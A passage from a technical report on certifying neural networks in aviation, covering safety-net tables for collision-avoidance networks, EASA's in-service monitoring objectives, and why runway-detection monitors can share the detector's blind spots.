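These monitors can only estimate when the model is wrong, but for some systems engineers can determine this in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do so in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for the climbing and turning systems used in collision avoidance.

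Small neural networks replace the lookup tables in both systems, because the full table for turning alone would need at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current aircraft computers. The team runs the networks on every entry in the tables and stores the entries the networks get wrong, with the right answers, in a much smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

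The networks were right on 99.65% of the entries for turning and 97.77% for climbing, and the safety nets corrected the rest. The complete systems take up about 5 MiB and 223 MiB. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the system would be just as safe. The team uses no separate test dataset because it has already checked every input in the table.

This works only if the inputs form a finite grid, someone knows the right answer at every point on it, and the stored corrections fit in memory. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the grid points. The software moves each real encounter to the nearest one, and in the turning system the angles on the grid are 9° apart on average. The turning table also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), so the safety net has no corrections for faster aircraft.

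None of the three conditions holds for a runway camera. Nobody can list all the possible images, let alone label them. A table of the test images that the detector misread would not help in flight, because the camera will never take exactly the same image again.

### What happens after a missed condition turns up

A random test of 2,995 approaches has a 55% chance of missing a condition that occurs on 1 approach in 5,000. An airline with 400 flights a week will meet that condition about every three months. Two of EASA's objectives are meant to ensure that someone learns from these encounters.

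Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record in service, both to detect declining performance and to check that design assumptions hold, in particular those about the ODD. Under SA-03, it defines "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods" for those checks in advance. For example, an applicant that assumed a sun height below 10° on 3% of approaches might check the figure every three months and investigate if it exceeds 5%. EASA suggests that aircraft makers could treat this like certification maintenance, where scheduled checks are a condition of the approval. (As Christensen and colleagues note, the draft of Issue 3 renumbers the objectives.)

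If the aircraft saves only the pictures that a monitor rejected, the recordings will omit the most dangerous cases, in which the detector was wrong and every monitor accepted the picture. The applicant therefore also needs a random sample of accepted approaches, with the detector's boxes checked against navigation data. People have to look at the pictures too, because statistics on sun height will look normal even if a new type of runway light is dazzling the camera.

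If they find such a light, the applicant should first stop use of the system at airports that have it, then add lighting type to the ODD as a parameter and record its value for every existing test image. If the test images had filled all 80 cells but none shows the new lights, a parameter with two values doubles the number of cells to 160, and coverage falls from 100% to 50%. The applicant can then exclude the new lights permanently or record approaches to airports that have them, reserving some of those airports for testing.

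In its 2026 paper for aviation directors, EASA suggests that authorities ask early how an applicant will detect and manage drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This is sensible, but in-service monitoring can reveal a missed condition only after aircraft have flown in it.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

An ODD monitor would not catch snow if nobody had listed it as an operating condition. An out-of-distribution monitor has a better chance, because a snowy image should look unusual if the training images contain no snow.

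But the monitor can detect the snow only if the snow changes something it measures. In the runway study, someone chose the four image properties, and that list can be incomplete, just like a list of operating conditions. A monitor that learns its own measures learns what is normal from the same pictures as the detector. If these include airports in pale desert, it might not flag white ground. ADIMA's anomaly detector did not flag the odd green lamp because it resembled the blue lamps in training.

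An error predictor depends even more on the detector, because it uses the detector's internal values. This may be why it caught only 6% of the errors in heavy noise.

Tests of the monitor can miss the same conditions. A monitor that catches fog, rain and blur may still miss snow. Guérin and colleagues describe researchers who left some kinds of object out of the training data and then tested whether the monitor rejected them. An applicant could do the same with conditions, leaving out night, then rain, then low sun, and redeveloping the monitor each time. The results would give some idea of how the monitor handles a condition nobody thought of, though that condition could be harder to detect than any of these.

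A check is less likely to share the detector's mistakes if it uses information the detector doesn't. Given the aircraft's approximate position and the runway it is cleared for, conventional software can calculate where that runway should appear in the picture and reject a box anywhere else. With the *LARD 2.0* camera settings, a parallel taxiway 200 metres from the runway appears about 90 pixels away from it at a distance of 2 kilometres. An error of 20 metres in the aircraft's position shifts the runway's expected position in the picture by only about 9 pixels, so the software could reject a box around the taxiway whether snow, glare or something unknown caused the mistake. It could not detect a box that is misplaced by 5 pixels, and without satellite navigation or another independent source of position, it could not check the box at all.
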